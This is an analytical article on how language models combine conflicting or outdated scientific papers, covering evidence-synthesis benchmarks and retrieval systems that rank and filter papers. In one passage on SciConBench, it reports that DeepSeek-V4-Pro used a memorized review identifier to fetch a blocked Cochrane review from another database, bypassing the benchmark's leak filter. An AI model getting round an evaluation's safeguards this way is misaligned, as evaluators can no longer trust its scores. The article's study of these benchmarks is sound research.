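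GPT-5.5 handled differences in context better. One claim concerned the cancer drug olaparib as maintenance after a patient's first treatment, but the added paper reported a benefit in patients who had relapsed. The model disregarded that paper in all five calls. It did the same in two other cases where the added evidence was positive but did not apply to the claim.

### Asking the model to explain itself

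When Naphade gave the models all the documents for a question, they agreed with the majority view 68% to 73% of the time. The majority view on the web is probably also common in their training data, so they might often have agreed with it without the documents, and their agreement doesn't establish that they were counting documents.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. But shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out in this average, and Naphade asked for the reasoning only after the model had given an answer. The result therefore provides little evidence about current models that reason before they answer.

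The models detected that the documents disagreed at least 89.8% of the time and identified which side a document took at least 76.2% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B was much worse at judging which document had influenced its answer. Naphade asked it to name the document whose removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. It was right for 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing among roughly nine documents. Newer models may do better, but removing papers one at a time is a more reliable way to find out which one influenced an answer than asking the model.

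### How much the prior answer counts

Both retrieved evidence and the model's prior belief affect its answer. Kawada and Kellis measured their relative influence in 12 open models, using more than ten million trials in which a user or a software tool proposed an answer. The tasks included arithmetic, working out genotypes from a family tree and finding protein-coding stretches in DNA.

They describe the result with a modified version of Bayes' rule. For two competing answers,

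log odds after = w × log odds before + strength of the evidence

Bayes' rule gives the prior its full weight (w = 1). In the arithmetic tests, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 for all nine models measured. The models were still more likely to adopt an answer if they had already assigned it a high probability, but they gave up their own answers too easily.

Suppose a model gives a 10% probability, or odds of 1:9, to the claim that one gene affects another. It then reads a passage that should multiply those odds by 9. Bayes' rule gives even odds, or 50%. If the model instead underweights its prior, with w = 0.4, the prior odds against the claim shrink from 9:1 to about 2.4:1, and the same passage raises the probability to 79%.

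If a second passage of equal strength follows, the same rule discounts the result of the first, so the second passage multiplies the odds by about 4 instead of 9. That increase is too small if the passages are independent and too large if one is a copy of the other. The rule also gives more weight to the later passage, and Kawada and Kellis report matching order effects. HealthContradict found a preference for the earlier document, perhaps because both documents were in the same prompt.

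Errors in retrieved papers are especially harmful when the model has learned the same errors, because it is already likely to accept them. This is a particular concern in biology, where the training data may include the same papers that a search returns. The model may learn during training a false claim that has become accepted in the literature, then treat the retrieved papers as confirmation.

Checking an answer doesn't necessarily prevent this. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a wrong answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when it appeared as a suggestion. The figure reached 99.4% in the scientific tasks. Like GPT-5.5 with the two STRIVE papers, these models could judge correctly in one task and fail to use that judgement in another. But they are open models, and the scientific tasks are puzzles with definite answers, so the exact figures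 may not apply to frontier models reading papers.

Documents may change the answers of larger models less. Naphade measured how far documents moved the probability of "yes" in ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The fitted shift fell from 0.18 for the smallest model to about 0.12 for the largest. Naphade also describes DeepSeek-R1-8B as about ten times more changeable than Llama 3.1 70B, but the figures behind that comparison closely match net changes across all questions, in which shifts towards "yes" and "no" cancel out. Kawada and Kellis found that size alone did not determine how a model used evidence. Neither result shows whether the largest models of 2026 resist good evidence or only bad evidence.

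Tests on recent frontier models suggest that repetition still works best when the repeated answer is already plausible. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) measured how Claude Opus 5.5 chose between words as more voices favoured an alternative. In one sentence, its preferred word was "wanton". One voice for "senseless" shifted its choices by 4 percentage points, two voices by 37 and ten by 97. Ten voices for "limited", which didn't fit the sentence, had no effect. The test involved word choice rather than scientific conclusions. If the pattern carries over to biology, repeated false claims could be persuasive, because even a false claim about two well-studied genes is usually plausible.

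A model can also favor familiar biology over the evidence in the prompt, as Claude Opus 5 often did when Zeevi and colleagues gave it reports from invented laboratories. A strong model may therefore give up its own answer too easily in one setting and stick to what it expects in another.

### Outdated papers

A retrieved paper may have been reasonable when it was published but overturned since. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) tested how outdated and contradictory abstracts affect answers about medicines. They took six standard questions about each of 1,476 medicines, such as how to use it and what side effects it has, from Australian government information for patients. They then searched PubMed for abstracts published between 1975 and 2025 and selected up to 20 per question from a spread of years.

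Five models answered from five abstracts at a time. The researchers chose either the abstracts most similar to the question, those that contradicted the others most, or those that contradicted the others least. They compared each answer with the official text using ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share. ROUGE-1 is a poor measure of correctness because "take with food" and "do not take with food" share most of their words.

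Averaged over the five models, the score was 0.131 with the most similar abstracts, 0.118 with the least contradictory and 0.114 with the most contradictory. Javadi and colleagues report an 18.2% fall from the first score to the last, but the scores in their table give about 13%. Most of that fall occurred between the most similar and the least contradictory abstracts, so it probably reflects less relevant text. The scores for the two sets chosen by level of contradiction differed by less than 4%.

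The study also can't show how outdated evidence affects a model's answers, because the researchers never compared answers based on old abstracts with answers based on new ones. Their formula for the "most similar" set also favored recent papers, which mixes relevance with age. Abstracts from after 2010 had higher contradiction scores than those from before 2000. But software gave each pair of abstracts the score of its most contradictory pair of sentences, so longer abstracts had more chances to score high. If newer abstracts tend to be longer, this could explain part of the trend.

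The models were small or are now old, and the questions were about prescribing rather than mechanisms, so the scores are a poor guide to how a current model would handle biology papers. The underlying problem may persist in better models. Krishna and colleagues cite Wallat and colleagues (2026), who found that larger models could explain which of two facts was more recent but did not consistently use this in their answers. For gene regulation, a direct test would pair an early finding with a later experiment that overturned it, then swap only the dates. If the model's answer stayed the same, it was not using the dates.

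## Matching expert conclusions and judging study quality

A model that is sensitive to the order and repetition of papers might still reach the right conclusion from most sets of them. One way to test this is to give the model studies that experts have already combined and compare its conclusion with theirs. This is possible in medicine because experts regularly publish systematic reviews, in which they collect all the eligible studies on a question, assess them by a stated method and draw a conclusion. The best known come from Cochrane, an international non-profit organisation whose reviews are mostly about treatments.

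Cochrane reviewers use a scheme called GRADE to rate the certainty of their conclusions as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers lower the rating if the trials were poorly run, had conflicting results, were too small, or tested different patients or treatments from those the review is about. They also lower it if some results seem to have gone unpublished. Each rating applies to one outcome, so reviewers can be highly certain that a drug relieves pain and very uncertain whether it causes bleeding.

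DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, ran an early test of whether models' summaries follow the balance of the evidence, using about 2,600 Cochrane reviews and a larger set of film reviews. The summaries changed too much when the inputs were reordered and too little when the mix of positive and negative inputs changed. On films, GPT-4's summaries tracked the critics' overall score more closely than human-written ones did. The Cochrane results are harder to trust, because software had to judge whether each summary reported a significant effect. The software was right for 68.6% of the human-written summaries, but about two thirds of the reviews found no significant effect, so answering "no significant effect" every time would have been right almost as often.

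### Given the same studies as the experts

Multiple-choice questions can be scored without interpreting a summary. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, May 2025) introduced MedEvidence, a set of 284 such questions drawn from 100 Cochrane reviews. The model receives the studies the reviewers used, as full articles where these are free to reuse and as abstracts otherwise. Each question asks how an outcome with one treatment compares with the outcome with another, and the model must choose "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

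Of the 24 models tested, DeepSeek V3 scored highest at 62.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 60.4%. The studies clearly helped DeepSeek V3, which scored only 32.4% from memory, and four other models gained at least 13 points from them. Supplying papers worked much better here than it did for Gemma 2 on the K562 gene pairs, but here experts had already chosen the papers.

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) published a version under the same title that adds a 25th model and a comparison with doctors. Three clinicians each answered 20 questions, spending about ten minutes on each, and averaged 71.7%. With so few answers, their nine-point lead over DeepSeek V3 could easily be due to chance. Their average still shows that 100% is not a realistic target for a quick reading of the same material.

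Accuracy generally fell as the studies got longer, except in models with more than 100 billion parameters. The longest fifth of inputs started at about 15,000 tokens, which is short for a current model, so this weakness may matter less now. The number of studies made no clear difference, and shuffling them had no significant effect. Even on questions with only one study, no model reached 60% accuracy, so much of the difficulty did not come from conflict between papers.

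All the models did badly when the correct answer was "uncertain effect". One question was whether daily testing of pupils and staff exposed to COVID-19 led to more or fewer infections than sending them home for ten days. The only study found no significant difference, and DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". None of the models gave the reviewers' answer, which was "uncertain effect" because many staff test results were missing and the margin of error was wide enough to include a benefit or a harm.

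Some of these errors may come from the labels. If reviewers wrote "no significant difference", the correct answer became "no difference", even though other reviewers might have called the effect uncertain based on the same numbers. On one question about draining fluid after surgery, one study gave mixed results and another found no significant difference. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect", which seems defensible, but the reviewers had pooled the results and reported no significant difference.

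#### Asking for a grade

Polzak and colleagues also tried prompting the models to summarise each study's design and population and to grade its evidence. This helped the five weakest models, but several of the best did worse, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%. Even with this prompt, the models did worse on questions where the reviewers had rated the evidence as less certain.

This is weak evidence that models can't use grades, because the prompt, unlike GRADE, ranked studies mainly by type, from reviews of randomised trials down to expert opinion. Such a scale hardly separates studies that are all randomised trials, and it would not account for the missing test results in the COVID-19 study. The prompt also split the task into two steps, so the model answered from its own summaries and might have lost details it needed. A fairer test would ask the model about missing data, sample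 size and the other reasons for lowering a GRADE rating, and would keep the full studies in the prompt.

### When no single study gives the answer

Source concordance is the share of a question's supplied studies that individually point to the correct conclusion. DeepSeek V3 was right 92.5% of the time when all the studies did so and 41.2% when none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models, unlike human experts, struggle to judge the quality of evidence and to remain sceptical of it.

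The gap partly reflects how concordance was measured. DeepSeek V3 saw one study at a time, and the study counted as concordant if the model chose the correct answer. If the model misread a study, that study would count as pointing to the wrong conclusion, and the model would probably misread it again when answering the full question. For questions with a single study, labeling the study and answering the question are almost the same task, which widens the gap between the two groups' scores whether or not the model can judge quality.

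To check DeepSeek V3's judgements of concordance, two clinicians each answered 50 questions from one study, and their judgements matched the model's 74% of the time. That is reasonable agreement, but it leaves about a quarter of the labels in dispute. Recalculating the accuracy figures with human labels would show how much of the gap remains.

Low concordance also doesn't mean that the studies are weak. One question was whether an untrained bystander giving CPR should pause chest compressions for rescue breaths. None of the three trials found a significant difference in survival, and one model's answer was that survival didn't differ. But when the reviewers pooled the trials, survival was 21% higher with continuous compressions (95% confidence interval 1% to 46%).

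Suppose the three trials were equally large and each found the same 21% increase in survival. The interval for each would run from 12% lower survival to 66% higher, so none would be significant alone. Together they would have three times the data, which would shrink the margin of error by a factor of √3, just enough for the combined interval to exclude zero. To detect the increase, a model would have to combine the numbers rather than count three verdicts of "no difference" or treat the trials more sceptically.

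In other cases, reaching the right conclusion required checking the trial's analysis. One trial reported that methylphenidate significantly reduced fatigue in people with Parkinson's disease, while the reduction with placebo was not significant. DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug worked, but the reviewers compared the two groups directly and found no difference. If fatigue falls by 5 points with a drug and 4 with a placebo, the first fall can be significant and the second not, even though the drug adds almost nothing.

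The 41.2% figure therefore combines failures of reading, arithmetic and scepticism, which would each need a different remedy. It also includes correct answers. DeepSeek V3 may have reached some of these by drawing on several studies that didn't individually give the experts' answer, although with five options some will be luck.

Models were less accurate when reviewers rated the evidence as less certain, which is better evidence of poor scepticism. Even this is hard to interpret, because "uncertain effect" was usually the correct answer when certainty was low, so a model that simply avoided that answer would show the same pattern.

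### Finding the studies as well

MedEvidence supplies the right studies, but in practice a model has to find them. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz et al., 2026) presents SciConBench, a Princeton-led benchmark that tests both finding studies and drawing conclusions from them. It turns each Cochrane review's stated aim into a question and uses the reviewers' conclusion as the reference answer. It had 9,214 questions in October 2026, and the researchers add new ones every month. A model can search the web, open pages and search papers, then has to write a conclusion of about a paragraph.

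A model could find the target Cochrane review and copy its conclusion. To prevent this, a filter removes pages from Cochrane's site, search results whose titles contain "Cochrane" or the title of a Cochrane review, and results published after the target review. When a model opens a page, the filter also blocks any text that contains "Cochrane" or the target's title. In a check of 150 tool outputs, the filter removed every copy of the target reviews, but some indirect leaks, such as news coverage, got through. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also used a review identifier it had memorized to fetch the article from a different database, a loophole the researchers then closed.

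#### Scoring a paragraph

Other models split each conclusion into atomic facts, statements that each contain one piece of information. A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, then labels each of the tested model's facts as supported by the review, contradicted by it, or neither. Precision is the share of supported facts multiplied by one minus the share of contradicted facts. Recall is the share of facts in the reviewers' conclusion that the model's answer covers. The score, F1, combines precision and recall.

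For example, suppose a model writes ten facts, of which the review supports five and contradicts two. Its precision is the share supported times the share not contradicted, or 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If it covers three of the reviewers' eight facts, its recall is 0.375 and its F1 is about 0.39. The F1 is therefore not the percentage of the answer that is correct, since the review supports 50% of the model's facts.

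The first tests used 268 reviews published after the end of January 2025, too late for any of the tested models to have seen them in training. The table gives the F1 scores for five of the eight systems, all from 2025. The last two in the table are versions of OpenAI models built for long research tasks, which the researchers tested only with search.

| Model | No search | Search, review available | Search, review blocked |
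|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |

By October 2026, the newer GPT-6.1 Sol had reached 0.411 with the review blocked. Some of that gain could come from memory, since a newer model may have seen reviews that the older ones could not have seen. To address this, the benchmark's dashboard, SciConBench (2026), tests the latest model from each of seven laboratories every month on both newly published reviews and a fixed set.

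Three models were also tested without search, and retrieving papers gave them almost no benefit once the review was blocked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.006, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than they had from memory. The result resembles Gemma 2's on the K562 gene pairs, but these models are much stronger and chose their own searches. The comparison puts retrieval at some disadvantage, because many Cochrane reviews update earlier editions whose conclusions the models may remember, and the filter can't block memory. The filter may also remove useful studies that mention Cochrane.

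The scores are far below the 0.95 that the reviewers' own conclusions received when Jung and colleagues submitted them as answers, but the test checks for exactly the facts in those conclusions. A second team of experts might reach the same verdict and still score lower for mentioning different details, and nobody has measured how such a team would score. The labels are also uncertain. Two doctors agreed on 69% of the precision labels and 83% of the recall labels, and the judge model agreed with them about as often.

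Contradictions are more worrying than omissions. Depending on the system, 45% to 84% of conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, contradicted the review in 51% of its answers even though the researchers had not blocked its access to it.

Jung and colleagues read 20 records of models at work to find out where things went wrong. In 18, the model had mishandled the evidence, for example by overstating the certainty of results that reviewers called "very uncertain" or by inventing an effect size. Six records showed problems with searching for or choosing sources. The sample is small, but it suggests that models often fail to combine evidence correctly even when the search goes well.

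#### Automating the reviewers' method

A language model may do better when it follows a reviewer's procedure than when it is simply asked for a conclusion. Bobrovitz et al. (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, report that their system, otto-SR, reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days. In a typical review, it wrongly excluded no studies and found two eligible ones that the original reviewers had probably missed. The pooled result became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one.

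Here a statistical calculation combines the results, so the model doesn't have to estimate the balance of evidence by reading. That would help with the CPR question, though someone must still judge whether the pooled trials are sound. The changed results also show that disagreeing with a published review isn't always a mistake, because the review may have missed studies. Other reports of success need checking too. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026) concludes that such systems need clearer reporting and stronger safeguards before people can routinely rely on them.

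### Why laboratory evidence is harder to combine

Trials of the same treatment usually measure similar outcomes in patients, such as deaths within a year. Reviewers can convert the results to a common scale and pool them into a single number that a model can try to match. There is usually no such number for a claim about how one gene affects another.

Studies of ATR and CD47, for example, can differ in the cells, the treatment and the molecule measured, so an average of their results would not describe any real cell. A biologist would more likely ask whether the results fit one mechanism, and might give the most weight to even a small experiment if it rules out an alternative.

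GRADE also applies only partly to biology. A biologist can still ask whether an experiment was well controlled and precise. But GRADE lowers the rating of evidence from a population other than the one in question, so almost every paper on ATR and CD47 would be rated down if the question were about K562 cells. Biologists also rarely write systematic reviews of such claims, so there are few expert conclusions to test a model against.

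### Grading experiments on genes and variants

The closest equivalent in biology comes from clinical genetics. ClinGen, a resource funded by the US National Institutes of Health, convenes experts to decide which genes cause a disease and which variants (differences in a gene's DNA sequence) are harmful. They read papers, many of them reports of laboratory experiments, and record what the evidence shows and how strong it is. For variants, they use short codes. BS3, for example, means strong evidence that a variant is benign, from well-established experiments in which it didn't damage the protein or the processing of its RNA. Separate panels adapt the rules to particular genes and diseases.

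*CGBENCH* (Queen, Zhang and Zou, 2025) tested whether eight models could apply these rules as the curators had. Each model received the full paper and the relevant rules. In the first task, it had to choose the correct evidence code for a variant. In the second, it was given a code and had to decide whether the paper met its requirements. In the third, which only four models took, it had to extract the experimental evidence linking a gene to a disease and score its strength. ClinGen gives each kind of experiment a default score, which curators raise or lower for factors such as sample size and how closely the experiment resembles human biology.

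| What the model had to get right | Best model | Score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a variant's evidence points towards or away from disease (precision) | GPT-4o | 0.861 | 0.524, random |
| The strength level in the code (precision) | GPT-4o | 0.517 | 0.144, random |
| The exact code (precision) | o4-mini | 0.420 | 0.038, random |
| Whether the paper meets a given code (F1) | GPT-4o | 0.634 | 0.605, always "met" |
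| Whether to raise, lower or keep a gene's default score (share correct) | o4-mini | 44.5% | 15.8%, random |

The models could usually tell which way the evidence pointed, but they were much worse at judging its strength. The best model scored 44.5% on judging whether a piece of evidence deserved more or less weight than usual, so it disagreed with the curators more often than not. Queen and colleagues describe this score as roughly random, although their random baseline was 15.8%.

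In the fourth row, GPT-4o's score of 0.634 is barely better than the 0.605 that a program would get by always answering "met". The 0.605 is calculated from the share of papers that met the code in question, which was 43%, whereas GPT-4o labelled 66% as meeting it. It correctly labelled 80% of the papers that met their code, but only 44% of those that didn't. Models also extracted too much evidence in the third task, averaging between 2.3 and 3.4 items per paper where the curators had recorded 1.3. Both errors would make a weak paper look like stronger support than it is.

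Showing the models earlier ClinGen decisions helped them choose codes, but didn't consistently help them decide whether a paper met a code. The examples also brought the models' explanations closer to the curators'. When GPT-4o chose the right code, a judge model found that its explanation matched the curator's 49% of the time without examples and 70% of the time with 30 examples. Some of this improvement may be in style, since the examples also showed the model how curators write.

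A more recent benchmark found a similar split between direction and strength. *VarLitBench and VarLitAgent for Benchmarking and Automating LLM-Assisted Functional Evidence Curation* tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on papers about experiments with variants. o4-mini had an F1 of 0.979 when deciding whether an experiment showed that a variant was damaging or harmless. But all four models had trouble assigning strength, such as distinguishing strong evidence of harm from moderate evidence. Deciding from an abstract whether a paper contained a relevant experiment was also harder than judging direction, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best F1 at 0.792.

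Even the high F1 score for direction may be misleading, because F1 can stay high when a model does badly on the less common answer. GPT-4o mini, for instance, scored 0.96 on this kind of task but got only 37% of the negative cases (presumably the experiments that found no damage) right, compared with 83% for o4-mini. A model with this weakness would tend to miss papers with evidence against a causal claim.

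The models in both benchmarks are now a year or more old, and newer ones may judge the strength of evidence better. ClinGen's curators also have a panel that has already decided what counts as strong evidence for a particular gene and disease. Researchers studying gene regulation appear to have no comparable rulebook for claims like "ATR raises CD47". Before asking a model to weigh a drug experiment in irradiated tumour cells against a knockdown in leukaemia cells, they would have to decide how much each should count.

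## Selecting and ranking papers before the model answers

A model can only use the papers included in its prompt. Most retrieval systems filter out some of the retrieved papers and rerank the rest before the model answers. These steps can remove irrelevant text, but they can also remove the only paper that disagrees with the others.

### How much of a search is useful

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts checked each stage of a RAG system by hand. The system searched PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks and clinical guidelines for 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It then gave the top 16 passages to GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B. The experts called a passage relevant if it at least partly supported a statement that a correct answer had to contain. They found that 22% of the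 passages were relevant and that 31% of the questions had no relevant passage.

The models were only moderately good at picking out the useful passages. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per answer, so 41% of its citations to retrieved text were relevant. That is about twice the share expected from random citing, but GPT-4o did not cite half of the relevant passages. With retrieval, the share of its answers with no factual error fell from 68% to 62%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. GPT-4o's drop amounts to a net 12 fewer error-free answers out of 200, some of which could be chance, and the experts agreed only moderately on which statements were true.

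In one of the errors, GPT-4o called a patient's level of the hormone prolactin, 28, abnormal because it used an upper limit of 25 from a retrieved passage about a different context. When it answered from memory, it called the level normal.

Kim and colleagues then tried two remedies. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the experts' labels to filter out irrelevant passages. They also had the model answer from memory first and used that answer as the search query. The table shows Llama's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with 16 retrieved passages.

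| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 67.2% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 66.0% |
| With filtering | 72.0% |
| With query rewriting | 73.4% |
| With both | 76.2% |

Kim and colleagues' largest reported gain is 12 points on another exam set, MedMCQA, but ordinary retrieval alone produced about 9 of those points. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points over no retrieval on the two harder sets and nothing on the other three. These figures are the best results from trying six different numbers of passages, so they are probably a little high. The filter discarded about a third of the relevant passages, and about four in ten of the passages it kept were irrelevant.

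### How PaperQA2 builds a shortlist

PaperQA2, the system behind ContraCrow, uses a more elaborate process to choose passages. Skarlinski and colleagues gave a language model four tools and had it act as an agent, meaning it chooses which tool to use next and can search again if the first results are poor.

1. **Search.** The agent turns the question into keywords, with a range of years if it wants one. The program fetches up to 12 papers by default, splits them into chunks and calculates an embedding for each chunk.
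2. **Gather evidence.** The program finds the 30 chunks closest to the question. A model reads each one separately, summarises anything that could help to answer the question, and scores the summary's relevance out of 10.
3. **Follow citations.** Starting from papers with a summary that scored at least 8, the program collects the papers they cite and the papers that cite them. It keeps those linked to at least a third of the starting papers, up to a limit of 12.
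4. **Answer.** The highest-scoring summaries, usually 15, go into a final prompt. The model answers with citations or replies that it cannot answer.

The summaries are the main difference from ordinary reranking. A typical chunk has 2,250 tokens and a summary has 200 to 400, so the final prompt can draw on much more text.

Skarlinski and colleagues tested PaperQA2 in 2024 on LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions about recent papers. Experts wrote each question so that the answer appears in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally in no other paper. PaperQA2 got 66.0% of all the questions right and declined to answer 21.9%. It was right on 85.2% of the questions it answered. Nine people who had biology doctorates or were in doctoral programmes also took the test, with about a week and full internet access. They got 67.7% of all the questions right and 73.8% of those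 they answered. PaperQA2 found about as many correct answers as they did and gave fewer wrong ones.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Accuracy fell significantly when they skipped the summaries and put the original chunks straight into the final prompt (p < 0.001). It fell further when GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3 70B wrote the summaries, so summarizing only helps if the model is good enough at it. Scoring 10 chunks instead of 1 helped a lot, but going from 10 to 30 added little. Following citations helped the system find the right paper more often, although the gain in accuracy was not clearly significant (p = 0.069). These tests compared three runs of each version on the same questions, so they mostly measure variation between runs.

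*PaperQA2* now uses GPT-6.1 Sol to write answers and GPT-6 Luna to write summaries, and by default it scores 10 chunks and keeps 5, according to Edison Scientific's current documentation. These models probably read passages better than the ones it used in 2024. However, LitQA2 can't measure how well either version chooses between conflicting papers, because almost every question has its answer in a single source.

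### Five papers in three orders

Suppose a biologist asks whether lowering gene A lowers gene B in leukaemia cells, and a search returns five papers. The papers and their scores are invented. The design score runs from 1 for a paper with no new data to 4 for an experiment that changed A in leukaemia cells.

| Paper | Relevance | Citations | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| A review stating that A raises B | 9 | 900 | 1 |
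| A drug against A lowers B in colon cancer cells | 8 | 240 | 3 |
| A drug against A lowers B in breast cancer cells | 7 | 60 | 3 |
| A and B rise together across 500 tumours | 6 | 410 | 2 |
| A screen turns A down in leukaemia cells and B doesn't change | 5 | 12 | 4 |

The leukaemia screen has the lowest relevance score because its passage covers hundreds of genes and mentions B once. If the prompt has room for three papers, ranking by relevance selects the review and the two drug studies. Ranking by citations selects the tumour survey instead of the breast cancer study. In both cases, every paper in the prompt supports the claim.

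Ranking the papers by study design selects the leukaemia screen, a direct test that found no effect, and the two drug studies, which found an effect in other cells. The screen might have missed a weak effect, but the model can use its result only if the paper is selected.

### Scoring the quality of evidence

Several systems have tried to build this kind of judgement into the ranking. *META-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), designed for medical questions, starts with 15 PubMed articles. Each article gets 1 to 7 points for its type of publication and a bonus if it is recent. A language model then checks the article's methods, including randomisation, missing data and bias, and adjusts the points to give a reliability score, r. The model also scores how closely the article's patients, treatment and outcome match those in the question, which Sun and colleagues call extrapolation (T). The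 final score is r² × T.

Squaring r gives reliability more weight than the match to the question. An article with a reliability of 6 and a match of 0.5 scores 36 × 0.5 = 18, so it ranks above one with a reliability of 4 and a match of 1, which scores 16 × 1 = 16. That may be reasonable for two trials of the same drug, but it is riskier in cell biology, where a careful experiment in the wrong cells can give the opposite answer.

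Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-R2*, use nine levels of evidence, from expert opinion (1 point) to systematic reviews (9 points). Their formula is

score = h × g × (1 + αu)

where h is the evidence level and g is how well the type of document suits the question. A question about how to do something, for example, calls for a description of a process. The last term, u, measures how much the document helps a small model to predict a reference answer, and α sets how much this counts. Because the formula multiplies h by g, a document has to do reasonably well on both.

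Both scales suit studies of patients. They offer little help in deciding whether a gene knockdown is better evidence than a drug experiment. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ViroBioTree*, describe a scale that is closer to laboratory biology, although it ranks database records and the output of a prediction program instead of papers. A user might ask what evidence supports the predicted function of a coronavirus protein. ViroBioTree scores each record as a weighted sum:

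| What the record is scored on | Weight |
|---|---|
| Matching keywords | 0.25 |
| Matching tags, such as "structure" | 0.20 |
| Right level of detail, such as a whole protein or one region | 0.20 |
| Reliability | 0.15 |
| Agreement with the predicted function | 0.15 |
| Adding a different kind of evidence | 0.05 |

Reliability ranges from 1.0 for experimentally determined structures to 0.2 for records marked low confidence, with 0.9 for descriptions reviewed by database curators and 0.7 for patterns from the prediction program.

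### How dissenting papers drop out

Scoring relevance doesn't have to remove dissent, because PaperQA2 looks for information that could help answer the question, and a contradictory finding about the same two genes clearly qualifies. PaperQA2 is more likely to lose dissenting papers when it follows citations. In one case that Skarlinski and colleagues describe, six starting papers cited 463 others. Under the default rule, the program dropped the 428 that only one starting paper cited. It kept the six that three or more cited, then filled the remaining six places with the most-cited of the 29 that two cited. This step is likely to drop dissenting papers that other researchers have overlooked, such as the one questioning lung surgery for colorectal cancer.

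Kim and colleagues trained their filter on expert labels that marked a passage "no support" whether it contradicted the reference answer or was irrelevant. This does little harm when an exam question has one accepted answer, but on a disputed question the filter could learn to discard the evidence for one side. Rewriting the query adds to the risk, because searching with the model's first answer will tend to find papers that resemble it.

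META-RAG removes outlying papers on purpose, in a step that Sun and colleagues call heterogeneity analysis. For each possible answer, a language model labels each article 1 if it supports the answer and 0 if it opposes it, and ignores the irrelevant ones. The program then calculates τ² (tau squared), a standard measure of how much studies disagree beyond chance. Since the method assumes the same sampling error v for every article, the formula simplifies to

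τ² = s² − v

where s² is the variance of the labels and a negative result counts as zero. The program leaves out each article in turn and calculates Δ, the share of τ² that disappears without it. If Δ reaches a set limit, the program drops the article unless its reliability score is high enough.

In the invented example, four papers support the claim and the leukaemia screen opposes it, so the labels are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their variance is 0.2. If v is 0.1, τ² is also 0.1. Removing the screen leaves labels that all agree, so τ² falls to zero and the screen's Δ is 1, the highest possible. Removing any one of the other papers instead raises the variance to 0.25 and τ² to 0.15, so each of them has a Δ of −0.5. The screen is the only paper at risk, and its Δ would be the same even if it were the only correct paper.

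The published algorithm keeps an article if it passes this test for any possible answer, which makes the filter less strict on multiple-choice questions. This rule doesn't affect yes/no questions, because the labels for "no" are the labels for "yes" reversed. Cochrane reviewers lower their GRADE certainty rating when results conflict, whereas dropping the outlier makes the evidence look more certain, because the remaining papers are more consistent than the literature as a whole.

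When two documents contain conflicting facts, Med-R2 also discards the one with the lower evidence level. It gives no credit for usefulness to a document that makes the reference answer less likely. Lu and colleagues take the reference answer from another language model, since a real user wouldn't have the correct answer. Documents that disagree with that model therefore rank lower.

ViroBioTree's formula has a similar bias. Suppose two records match a query equally well. An experimental structure that contradicts the predicted function gets 0.15 × 1.0 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.15 for reliability and agreement. A low-confidence record that agrees with the prediction gets 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 1.0 = 0.18, so it ranks higher. But Lai and colleagues compensate by reserving one of the eight places in the final selection for conflicting or negative evidence. If the search finds none, the program records that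 it is missing. Reserving a place is a simple rule that a system for ranking papers could copy. Another option is to keep every relevant paper and give the weaker ones less weight in a formula.

### Whether quality ranking improves answers

On 5,000 MedQA questions, Qwen2.5 32B scored 62.1% without articles, 60.3% with a random selection of the retrieved articles and 64.3% with META-RAG's selection. The smaller Qwen2.5 7B scored 50.6%, 47.2% and 51.0%. META-RAG's ranking more than offset the loss from random selection, raising accuracy above the score without articles by 2.2 points for the 32B model and 0.4 points for the 7B model.

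Sun and colleagues report an improvement of up to 11.4%, from Llama 3 8B on a smaller set of 300 questions. The model scored 44.0% with META-RAG and 32.6% with a random selection of articles, but 38.7% with no articles. The four scores for random selection are identical on two different sets of questions, which suggests a copying error.

They then removed one part of META-RAG at a time, using the same model and giving it between one and four articles.

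| Articles in the prompt | Full system | No reliability scoring | No heterogeneity analysis | No extrapolation scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.0% | 36.7% | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| 2 | 38.0% | 40.0% | 38.7% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 40.7% | 34.0% | 37.3% | 34.7% |
| 4 | 39.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 34.7% |

With 300 questions, each score has a margin of error of more than 5 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Matching articles to the patient was the only part whose removal lowered the score by more than 4 points every time. With two articles, the model did slightly better without the reliability scoring or the removal of outliers.

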